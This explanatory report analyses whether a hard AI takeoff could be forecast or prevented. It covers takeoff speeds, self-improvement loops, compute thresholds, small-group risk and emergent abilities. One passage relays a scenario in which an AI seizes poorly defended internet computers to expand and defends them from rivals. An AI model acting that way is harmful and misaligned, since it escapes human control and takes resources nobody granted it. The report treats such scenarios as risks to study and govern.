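# Whether a hard takeoff can be predicted or prevented when AI research is dispersed

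## What is a hard takeoff, and what would count as predicting or preventing one?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months or less. In a soft takeoff, the same rise happens slowly enough for people to respond along the way. People disagree about how fast AI would improve once it can do most intellectual work as well as people can, including designing better AI. If progress kept its old pace, governments and companies would have years to notice and correct mistakes, but if it sped up enough, the corrections would come too late.

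Hard takeoff was a speculative subject for decades and is less so now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Those companies intend to automate the rest of their research too. According to a long-standing argument, nobody could predict or prevent a hard takeoff when AI research goes on in many places at once. Judging that argument requires defining "hard", "predict" and "prevent", which each have several meanings.

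### How fast is hard?

In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel described three possible futures for human-level AI. In the capped intelligence scenario, hardware or software limits keep AI near the human level. In a soft takeoff, AI climbs well past that level on a timescale that "permits ongoing human interaction during the ascent". In a hard takeoff, AI climbs too quickly for people to interfere. They wrote that guesses about how long a hard takeoff would last ranged from a few milliseconds to weeks or months.

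Others set different thresholds. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts "minutes, hours, or days" (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). His moderate takeoff lasts months or years and his slow one decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the book. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, set a longer limit for a hard takeoff, "a few years or less", reasoning that even a few years might be too little time for society to react.

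A takeoff that lasted two years would be hard by Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition, moderate by Bostrom's, and too slow to count as hard by Bugaj and Goertzel's. A forecast of "a hard takeoff by 2030" is not very useful unless the forecaster gives the time limit for "hard." A limit of months is a reasonable middle, since few legislatures and fewer treaty negotiations move faster than that.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the end of a takeoff. Bostrom timed a rise in intelligence, as did Bugaj and Goertzel. Sotala and Yampolskiy timed a rise in power, ending with an AI in effective control of the world, which probably takes longer because it involves physical work. Luuk tried to quantify the difference by simulating agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. Each test took 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. An agent that always picked the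 best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. This result mostly follows from Luuk's assumption that the time per test is fixed however intelligent the agent is, and a clever enough agent might find quicker tests. Still, it is a fair reason to find a timescale of days more believable for software than for medicines or factories.

The starting point of a takeoff is also unclear. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. In that case, no single day would mark the arrival of human-level AI.

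A takeoff can also change speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a soft takeoff that lulls everyone for ten years until a hardware breakthrough turns it hard. They also describe a subtler case, in which AI does its share of the research almost instantly, so the human share sets the pace. Cutting the human share from all of the research to half doubles the speed. Cutting it from half to one hundredth makes research another fifty times faster (they say ninety-nine, but the correct figure is fifty). A long stretch of mild acceleration is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will stay mild.

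### Three routes

Sotala and Yampolskiy divided hard takeoffs by what drives them: more hardware, better hardware, or better software.

The first route starts from surplus hardware. Suppose computers become cheap faster than researchers learn to write human-level software. When somebody writes it, the world will already have enough machines to run thousands or millions of copies, perhaps at faster than human speed, and an improvement to one copy can spread to the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this a hardware overhang. More generally, an overhang is unused potential that people can use all at once when a constraint is removed. As rough evidence, they compared published estimates of the human brain's capacity, which ran from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, with the fastest supercomputer of November 2012, which reached 10^16. They warned that the two units do not convert reliably.

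Spare hardware still exists, but it is in the data centres of a few companies. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would use up spare hardware on the way to human-level AI if it was cheap and useful, and they have roughly done so by building their models on very large clusters of chips. But building a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the same machines can afterwards run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's present hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once models do AI research at expert level and cost about as much to run as today's.

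The second route is ever faster hardware, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call a speed explosion. An AI that thinks at human speed designs a chip on which it thinks twice as fast, and then designs the next chip in half the time. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit inside four years. Physical limits would eventually end the series, but it would slow well before that because hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Unless AI also took over most of the manufacturing, a speed explosion would be hard to fit within a limit of months.

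The third route is self-improving software. An AI builds a smarter AI, which builds a smarter one still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and called it an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues treat it as the most pressing case because it needs no new factories and developers can use an improved model to develop its successor almost immediately. They also apply Good's term to hardware-driven loops if years of advances arrive in months or less. Such a loop speeds up if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and otherwise dies away.

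An intelligence explosion is a mechanism and a hard takeoff is an outcome, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Surplus hardware might produce a hard takeoff with hardly any self-improvement, and a self-improvement loop might run out of easy gains before it got far past human level. The routes can also reinforce one another.

### The vocabulary of compute

All three routes run on chips, and so do most plans for blocking them, which makes a few technical terms unavoidable.

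Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both use computing power, or compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines compute to include supporting software and infrastructure as well as chips, and notes that extra compute during inference can also improve a model's answers. The size of the training run is therefore an incomplete guide to what a system can do.

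A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which measures the speed of a machine. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the total to a stock and the speed to a flow, like the water in a bath and the rate at which water leaves the tap.

An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware as powerful as one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip that performs about 989 trillion operations per second at a standard precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to outlaw any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Authorities would also have to approve and monitor training runs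 above 10^22 FLOP, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Such limits are called compute thresholds, and the wider approach of steering AI through the chips it needs is called compute governance.

Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, two years to perform 10^24, and two centuries to perform 10^26. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Real chips do not reach their theoretical speed, so the true times are longer.

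That calculation holds only for a fixed set of methods. Algorithmic progress means improving these methods, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it either as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability or as a rise in the capability achieved with a given amount of compute. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, a result that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes 10^24, and the time needed falls from two centuries to two years.

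### Three kinds of prediction, three kinds of prevention

Predicting a hard takeoff could mean naming the date it will begin, or the company, country or at least the kind of group where it will begin. In a weaker sense, it could mean recognising a takeoff soon after it has begun, with enough time left to act.

Predictions of dates are the least trusted. Sotala and Yampolskiy found that AI experts disagreed so much about when human-level AI would arrive that expertise did not seem to help. One reason they give is that people who forecast distant events get no quick feedback. Bugaj and Goertzel wrote more bluntly that nobody can predict "if or when" the jump will come.

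In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik expects a soft takeoff, in which many sectors of society advance together, and contrasts it with a harder one, in which a single project pulls away from the rest. Only the harder takeoff would have a single location that someone could name and an inspector could visit.

A warning takes less forecasting skill but depends more on institutions. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report measures such as the fraction of research contributions that comes from AI and how fast their algorithms are improving. The value of such a signal depends on the speed of the takeoff. If officials need three weeks to confirm it, they would still have most of a six-month takeoff in which to respond, but a takeoff that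 lasts days, like the one Bostrom describes, would be over before they finished.

Prevention can also mean different things. The most ambitious aim is to stop a hard takeoff everywhere, for as long as it would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues want this, possibly for decades, and accept that it requires every country's compliance or the suppression of those that refuse. A smaller aim is delay, or pacing, which means deliberately postponing AI of a given capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause in the United States alone might give around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China together might give perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

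The remaining aim is to make the rise of AI less sudden, turning a hard takeoff into a soft one. Bugaj and Goertzel count a takeoff as soft if developers deliberately slow it by constraining software or hardware. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar policy of limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. AI far beyond human ability would still arrive, but people could watch and intervene along the way.

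One of these can succeed while another fails. Suppose forecasters expect a hard takeoff in 2033 at one of the three largest American developers. In 2028 the government orders a one-year pause on large training runs, but the developers keep buying chips. The takeoff starts in 2030 at the second-largest developer, auditors spot it in the third week, and it lasts five months. The forecasters were right about the place, but their date was three years too late. The auditors' warning came early enough to be useful. The pause did not prevent the takeoff. It may well have delayed it, but it probably also made it more abrupt, because the developers had a year's worth of unused chips ready when the pause ended.

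A hard takeoff can sometimes be prevented without being predicted. An effective limit on large computing clusters would constrain the group that would otherwise have started one, even if no one knew which group that was or when the takeoff would have happened.

### The sceptical argument

The argument that a hard takeoff can be neither predicted nor prevented consists of four claims, and parts of it appear in Bugaj and Goertzel.

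1. Any of many groups could start a hard takeoff. Companies, universities, state programmes and private enthusiasts all do AI research, in many countries, so nobody knows where to look.
2. Nobody can foresee sudden jumps in ability. The last system before a jump may look much like the ones before it.
3. Bans drive research underground. Cautious groups obey and stop, while the others carry on in secret with less outside scrutiny than before.
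4. Nobody can monitor every group. A authority would have to find all of them, and one that it missed might be enough.

Some of the four claims could be true and others false. If only a handful of developers have the compute for a takeoff, an authority has far fewer groups to watch, and its inability to watch every group matters less. The claim about sudden jumps could be right without counting against a global limit on chips, since such a limit works without a forecast. Together, the four claims make a much stronger case against stopping a takeoff everywhere than against delaying one, because a delay can be worth having even if some group eventually gets around it.

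Sotala and Yampolskiy already covered both sides of the dispute. They cite several writers who thought AI was much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, which need a large infrastructure. They reply that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Which side is right depends on facts about chips, forecasts, past bans and inspection methods, and this report will test each of the four claims against those facts.

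## Could a hard takeoff start in a small private group?

The first of the sceptics' four claims is that any of many groups could start a hard takeoff. Many people work on AI, but few have the chips to build a leading model. The claim therefore depends on whether a small group could make up for its lack of chips with a better idea.

### Who does AI research

In late 2026 the strongest models on the market come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers of open-weight models are some months behind. They publish a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so anybody with enough hardware can download the model, run it and modify it. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Start-ups, university groups and hobbyists also work on AI, but most of them study or adapt models that somebody else trained.

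Even a developer that trains models efficiently needs a lot of hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, reports in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the training took 2.788 million chip-hours, against 30.84 million for a comparable model from Meta. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which also leaves out the experiments before the final run. If the figure is right, the same run would take about twenty years on sixteen chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

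*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports estimates of how many people could advance frontier AI, ranging from thousands to tens of millions. The low figure covers only the technical staff of the leading companies, while the high one includes every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure because the necessary skills are rare. Many of those people presumably work for the same few employers, so the number of separate groups is much smaller. The estimate also assumes that progress will keep requiring today's skills, so it might not include somebody working on a quite different approach to AI.

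### The lone project

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about a hard takeoff, which they called "foom". They mostly disagreed about whether it would be local, meaning confined to a single project that could advance far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

Yudkowsky expected that a single AI could go from unimpressive to far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours. He thought the AI of 2008 mainly lacked the right algorithms, and guessed that a desktop computer of that year could run a mind about as smart as a human's. If so, whoever found those algorithms would not need a data centre and would not attract attention.

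Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve the tools again, and keeps the results to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor to back such a company. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

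Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He thought the most important factors were how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further, and how much early wins make later wins easier. An AI that redesigns itself improves its own ability to design, whereas a computer mouse makes a programmer slightly quicker at building the next tool without changing the programmer's brain.

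Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if competitors start with very unequal resources. Information leaks and shared standards shrink it. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information about them leaked so easily.

Eighteen years later, both men have been right about some things. Hardware mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. Nearly all leading language models now share one basic design, the transformer, so a technique that works at one company usually works at the next, much as Hanson predicted. But Yudkowsky correctly dismissed Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson admired. In a 2016 conversation, Hanson argued that the brain appears to consist of many different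 modules, and that improving one of them does little for the whole system (Open Philanthropy 2016). Language models don't fit that picture well, since they learn translation, programming and law from a single training method.

Information also leaks less than it used to. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Hanson himself lists secrecy among the things that make a runaway lead more likely. But the companies with secrets worth keeping are mostly the ones with the most chips, so secrecy hardly helps a lone project. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* disputes Yudkowsky's apparent belief that an organisation as small as his own institute could beat Google or the US Department of Defense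 to human-level AI, and recent history supports that criticism.

### Small steps and many competitors

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a related case against Yudkowsky, based more on incentives than on the history of tools. AI is worth so much money that many people are looking for ways to improve it, so if a far better method were easy to find, somebody would probably have found it already. Christiano also argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is merely decent at it, and people will use it. By the time the excellent one arrives, competing systems will be nearly as good.

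Christiano made this view measurable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extremely fast by historical standards, as the world economy now takes well over a decade to double. In his view, people would see the change coming in the economic figures, and many organisations would share in it.

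Scott Alexander, summarizing the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, writes that the outcome of a gradual takeoff depends mostly on ordinary economic and political competition, with partial exceptions for the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies. In a sudden takeoff, he writes, there is little warning, and whoever has the first such AI controls what happens next.

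Christiano's argument is strong for any technology that is useful when half finished. A language model that gets half its answers right already has customers, and their money pays for the next model. The argument is weaker for technology that does nothing until it is nearly complete. The standard example is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out below a certain mass of uranium but grows exponentially above it. The risk from a small private group therefore depends heavily on whether AI capable of a hard takeoff would be useful at earlier stages of its development.

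### A brain-like method

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks a hard takeoff could start in a small group. He believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI will, using a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain. He points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is a fairly uniform sheet of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and people used it to invent farming, science and computers without any change to its design. He concludes that a compact and very general learning method exists, though nobody has yet worked out what it is.

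Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind from scratch would take about one consumer gaming chip, which he puts at a thousand times less computing than developers used for language models in 2022. A training run might last a couple of weeks. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and thirty person-years, spread over two years at most. He would not rule out a single training run that reaches both in the same week. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups and individuals could use it. None of this requires AI that improves itself, though self-improvement could speed up the final progress to superintelligence.

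Byrnes argues that a promising brain-like AI would need little more work to become superhuman. He says language models gain a lot of ability quickly by imitating human text, but then stay near the level of what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Once such a program reaches the level of a skilled human, which takes a lot of work, getting it far beyond any human takes very little more.

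Byrnes can answer Christiano that a half-working brain-like AI would be worse than a language model at everything anyone pays for, so it would attract little money or attention until shortly before it overtook people.

The weakest part of the case is the hardware estimate. Byrnes does not defend it in the essay, and says it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. But most of his conclusions about small groups depend on it. If the method needed ten thousand chips instead of one, there would be only a few possible developers instead of tens of thousands. The brain proves that an efficient learner is possible, but not that the first working version would be efficient. AlphaZero fits his case poorly, since DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips to generate its practice games. Byrnes expects researchers to find the large efficiency gains early, while the method still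 looks irrelevant. They may, but researchers usually do little work on the efficiency of a method that nobody thinks is important.

Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found the method by arguing that good ideas sometimes come late. His examples are wheeled suitcases, which took people a long time to invent, and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, which partly supports him because it shows that an answer can exist for a long time before anyone finds it. But Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids like search engines, and their recent record in mathematics makes that look doubtful. If AI finds the brain-like method, it will most likely do so for whoever runs the most AI researchers, rather than for a hobbyist.

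### What it takes to invent something

Byrnes's method is hypothetical, but one can look up how much compute past inventions took. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined the published recipes of two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. For each one, he found the original paper, added up the compute used to train all the models in that research, and noted how fast the researchers' hardware was.

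Many of the compute totals are tiny. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 ran all the experiments in their paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 at full theoretical speed could repeat them all in about eleven hours.

About half of the 36 innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed no more total compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Nine needed almost no total compute, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and nobody has to train a whole model to check them. Some of those nine still need many chips at once. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, which spreads a model over many chips, on hardware as fast as about fifty H100s.

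This is the best evidence for the view that a small group could matter, but Barnett acknowledges its limits. Papers describe the experiments that worked and leave out earlier failures. Other teams often did the expensive job of checking that an idea still works in a large model. The list also omits innovations that companies keep secret and methods for the later stages of training. The true costs were therefore higher. However, most of these researchers had plenty of compute and would have used less if they had needed to.

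Two further problems matter more for small groups. First, the list gives every innovation the same weight, so a minor adjustment counts as much as the transformer. Second, the innovations came from many teams in many organisations over many years. A group with eight chips might have developed any one of those that needed little compute, but it is very unlikely to have developed all eighteen or so.

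The compute used to develop innovations is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, Barnett found that the total compute behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. If that growth continued to 2028, the typical innovation would require around a thousand H100s. Faster hardware explains only part of the rise. Researchers may be running out of ideas that they can test with little compute, which would make progress harder for small groups, or they may be using the bigger machines they now have.

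### What it takes to profit from it

An AI invention has to be worth something to the people who make it, and its value often depends on how much compute they have. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular inventions to try to find out which ones produced the gain.

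They measured each gain as a function of compute. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For most innovations, f(C) was less than 2 and roughly constant across model sizes.

The transformer, by contrast, was about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the larger compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a gain of roughly 350-fold. The gain grows because the two designs improve with compute at different rates. If the old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a, then the efficiency gain f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1−a/b). If a/b were 0.75, a developer with 10,000 times more compute would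 get ten times the efficiency gain from the same invention.

The other innovation whose value grew with scale was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which brought a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. Together, these two changes made up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for at those budgets. For very small models, a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than chips improved over a similar period.

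A small group therefore has trouble both recognising and using a great idea. An idea as important as the transformer might look like a small improvement, or even a slight step backwards, when tested on a few chips. Conversely, Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones.

These results also fit poorly with Hanson's and Christiano's views. One change of architecture accounts for 72% of the measured gains, which looks more like Yudkowsky's crucial insight than like thousands of small ones. Gundlach and colleagues describe a history of long, slow refinement with rare jumps. But Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about who benefits from a jump, since the benefit went mostly to people with large computers.

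The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and small errors in the measured slopes would change the totals a lot. Few people have tried hard to make LSTMs work at scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out newer training methods that teach models to reason at length. It also doesn't rule out a future method that works best on small machines, the kind Byrnes has in mind.

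### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues explain why small groups probably would not catch up even if the next big improvement helped everybody equally.

A model's performance p can be modelled as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. The cost of training a system to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

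Such progress has two effects. It lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance a given budget can buy, so those who were ahead move further ahead (the performance effect).

In an invented example, a large company spends $1 billion on training, a medium-sized firm $10 million and a hobbyist $10,000. A dangerous ability costs $3 billion to produce today, and the cost falls tenfold in each period. The company can afford it after one period, the firm after three and the hobbyist after six. But by then, the company's $1 billion buys training that would have cost $1 quadrillion at the start.

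If a hard takeoff begins when AI reaches some level of ability, the largest developer will normally reach that level first. Hobbyists will reach it much later, after the takeoff has happened or someone has found a way to prevent it. Small groups become a serious problem if the large developers stop or are stopped, and the ban then has to last for a long time while the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

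Pilz and colleagues discuss several complications. If performance hits a ceiling, the leaders stall and the others catch up, although a ceiling low enough to matter would also make a hard takeoff less likely. Leaders can also publish their models' weights or have them stolen, which gives a small group capabilities it could never have afforded to develop. This is probably the most realistic way for a private group to get close to the frontier, but it would still have only a few machines to run the model on.

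Their basic model also assumes that everyone shares in each improvement. They relax this assumption by supposing that large companies keep their discoveries secret, but a small group could do the same. A developer with 80,000 chips has 10,000 times as much hardware as a group with eight, so the group would need a method about 10,000 times as efficient to match it. The group would need that advantage on eight chips, a scale at which past breakthroughs have helped least. A 10,000-fold gain is about what the whole field got from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Byrnes's argument requires a leap of roughly this size, and he expects one.

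### What AI workers change

Small groups have always been short of people as well as chips. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, may solve the shortage of people. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research before long, and points out that anyone can copy an AI that does research, sometimes onto consumer hardware. Five people with good agents could then do as much work as a large department, and the figure of tens of thousands of capable people would be a poor guide to who can do research.

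They would still have to test their ideas. An agent on a rented or downloaded model can propose a hundred new training methods in an afternoon, but somebody then has to train models to see which of them work. On eight chips, the agents and the experiments compete for the same machines. (Mathematics needs no such experiments, which is a reason to be careful about reading AI's success there as a sign of what it could do for AI research in a garage.)

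According to Scher, no public evidence settles how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research. If running experiments is the main obstacle, agents will help a small group only a little. If the main obstacle is a lack of good ideas, agents will help a small group a great deal, but they will help the largest developers more, because those developers can run far more agents. The small group's best hope is a problem that the large developers have overlooked and that takes only a modest amount of thought and hardly any testing to solve.

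### Three starting points

A takeoff in a leading laboratory would require the fewest new developments. These laboratories already have the chips, thousands of skilled staff and the best existing models. They still lack AI good enough to take over most of the research, but they are openly trying to build it. They are also easy to find, so the sceptics' point that nobody knows where to look applies poorly to them.

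A secret state project would be harder to find. Scher imagines a covert "Manhattan Project" with excellent security and hidden data centres, which the outside world might not suspect exists. It would have to obtain a large number of chips and recruit from a small pool of experts without anyone noticing that either were missing. It could save years by stealing a model from a company. In 2011 Yudkowsky said that "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing", though he added that this could change over the next few decades. His remark is less reassuring now, because a government could copy a method already known to work and would mainly have to pay for it.

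A small private group would need much more luck. Scher expects academics and other researchers with few resources to make progress, if any, either slowly with contributions from many people or through a new paradigm. To start a hard takeoff, they would have to find a method thousands of times more efficient than the leaders', recognise it using only a handful of chips, and keep it secret while they developed it. Even then, eight chips could run only a limited number of copies of an AI. To grow, the group or its AI would have to rent more hardware, buy it or break into it. Yudkowsky considered an AI that seizes the internet's poorly defended computers and then defends them against rivals. If the method needed as little computing power as Byrnes thinks, this might not take long.

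A small group might find the decisive idea, but the takeoff itself seems more likely to happen at a large company. Something like this happened in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two gaming chips and won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Other teams copied the method almost at once, and Google hired all three researchers within months.

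## Can sudden jumps in AI capability be forecast from earlier models?

The sceptics' second claim is that nobody can foresee sudden jumps in ability. Before training a new model, developers can forecast quite precisely how well it will predict text on average. They have been much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do, which is what matters for a hard takeoff.

### Smooth averages, sudden skills

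A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 means a loss of 0.11. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

As models grow, their average loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. A common form is L(N) = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters in the model, c is a constant and α is a negative number. A developer can fit the curve to small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that such relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they are patterns in past data and may break down at larger scales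 than anyone has tried.

A model can learn a single skill abruptly without visibly changing its average loss. Suppose predicting one token in 10,000 requires adding three-digit numbers. If the model suddenly learns to add, and its loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.1, its average loss falls by only about 0.0003. If it learned thousands of skills at different times, the many tiny drops would together look like a smooth slope. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed this explanation, which they called the quantization model.

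### Is the jump only in the measurement?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did far better at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP, so the task alone did not determine the threshold.

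A telling example is a test called Word in Context, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with about eight times as much compute and no such change, so the people who knew GPT-3 best had misjudged what a bigger model of the same kind would do.

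In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is correct. If a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^L. For a task of ten steps:

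| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, while the success rate rises from almost zero to about 75%. A small test makes the change look even sharper. A model with a 3% success rate would fail every question on a 20-question test more than half the time, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability.

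Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability depended on how its answers were scored. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a multiple-choice answer full marks or none. They also produced previously unreported "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

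Forecasters can predict a jump in performance on a multi-step task by measuring how often earlier models get each step right. Suppose that a task has ten steps, all of which must be done correctly, and that two successive models get each step right with probability 0.7 and 0.9. The error rate per step has fallen by a factor of three, from 0.3 to 0.1. If it falls by the same factor again, the next model will complete the task about 71% of the time, up from 35% for the previous model.

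But calling it a mirage is a little misleading, because people usually need the whole task done. A program with one bad line may not run, and an AI that gets nine of a research project's ten steps right may still need a human to finish it. The effects of AI could therefore change abruptly once it can finish projects alone, even if every underlying skill improved gradually. The formula is also only approximate because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, the steps are not really independent. An AI that can notice and repair its own mistakes might improve faster than the formula predicts, while one early misunderstanding might ruin every later step.

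Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the reply had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. The researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with two gradual measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. Performance still rose sharply once the model's training loss fell below a certain level.

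If a capability appeared at a particular loss, that threshold would help with forecasting, because loss is what developers can predict. But nobody can locate the threshold until someone has trained a model that crosses it.

### Luck in the training run

Two models with the same design and training data can end up with different abilities because training starts from random internal numbers and presents the data in a random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed. Scaling studies usually train only one model at each size, which hides this variation.

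Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Testing only one model per size could have shown either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seed.

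Suppose a skill has a 10% chance of appearing in a small model, 40% in a medium one and 90% in a large one. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has about a 49% chance of seeing the skill only in the large model, and about a 32% chance of seeing it in the medium and large models only. It would probably report a threshold in either case, though the underlying odds have no sharp threshold.

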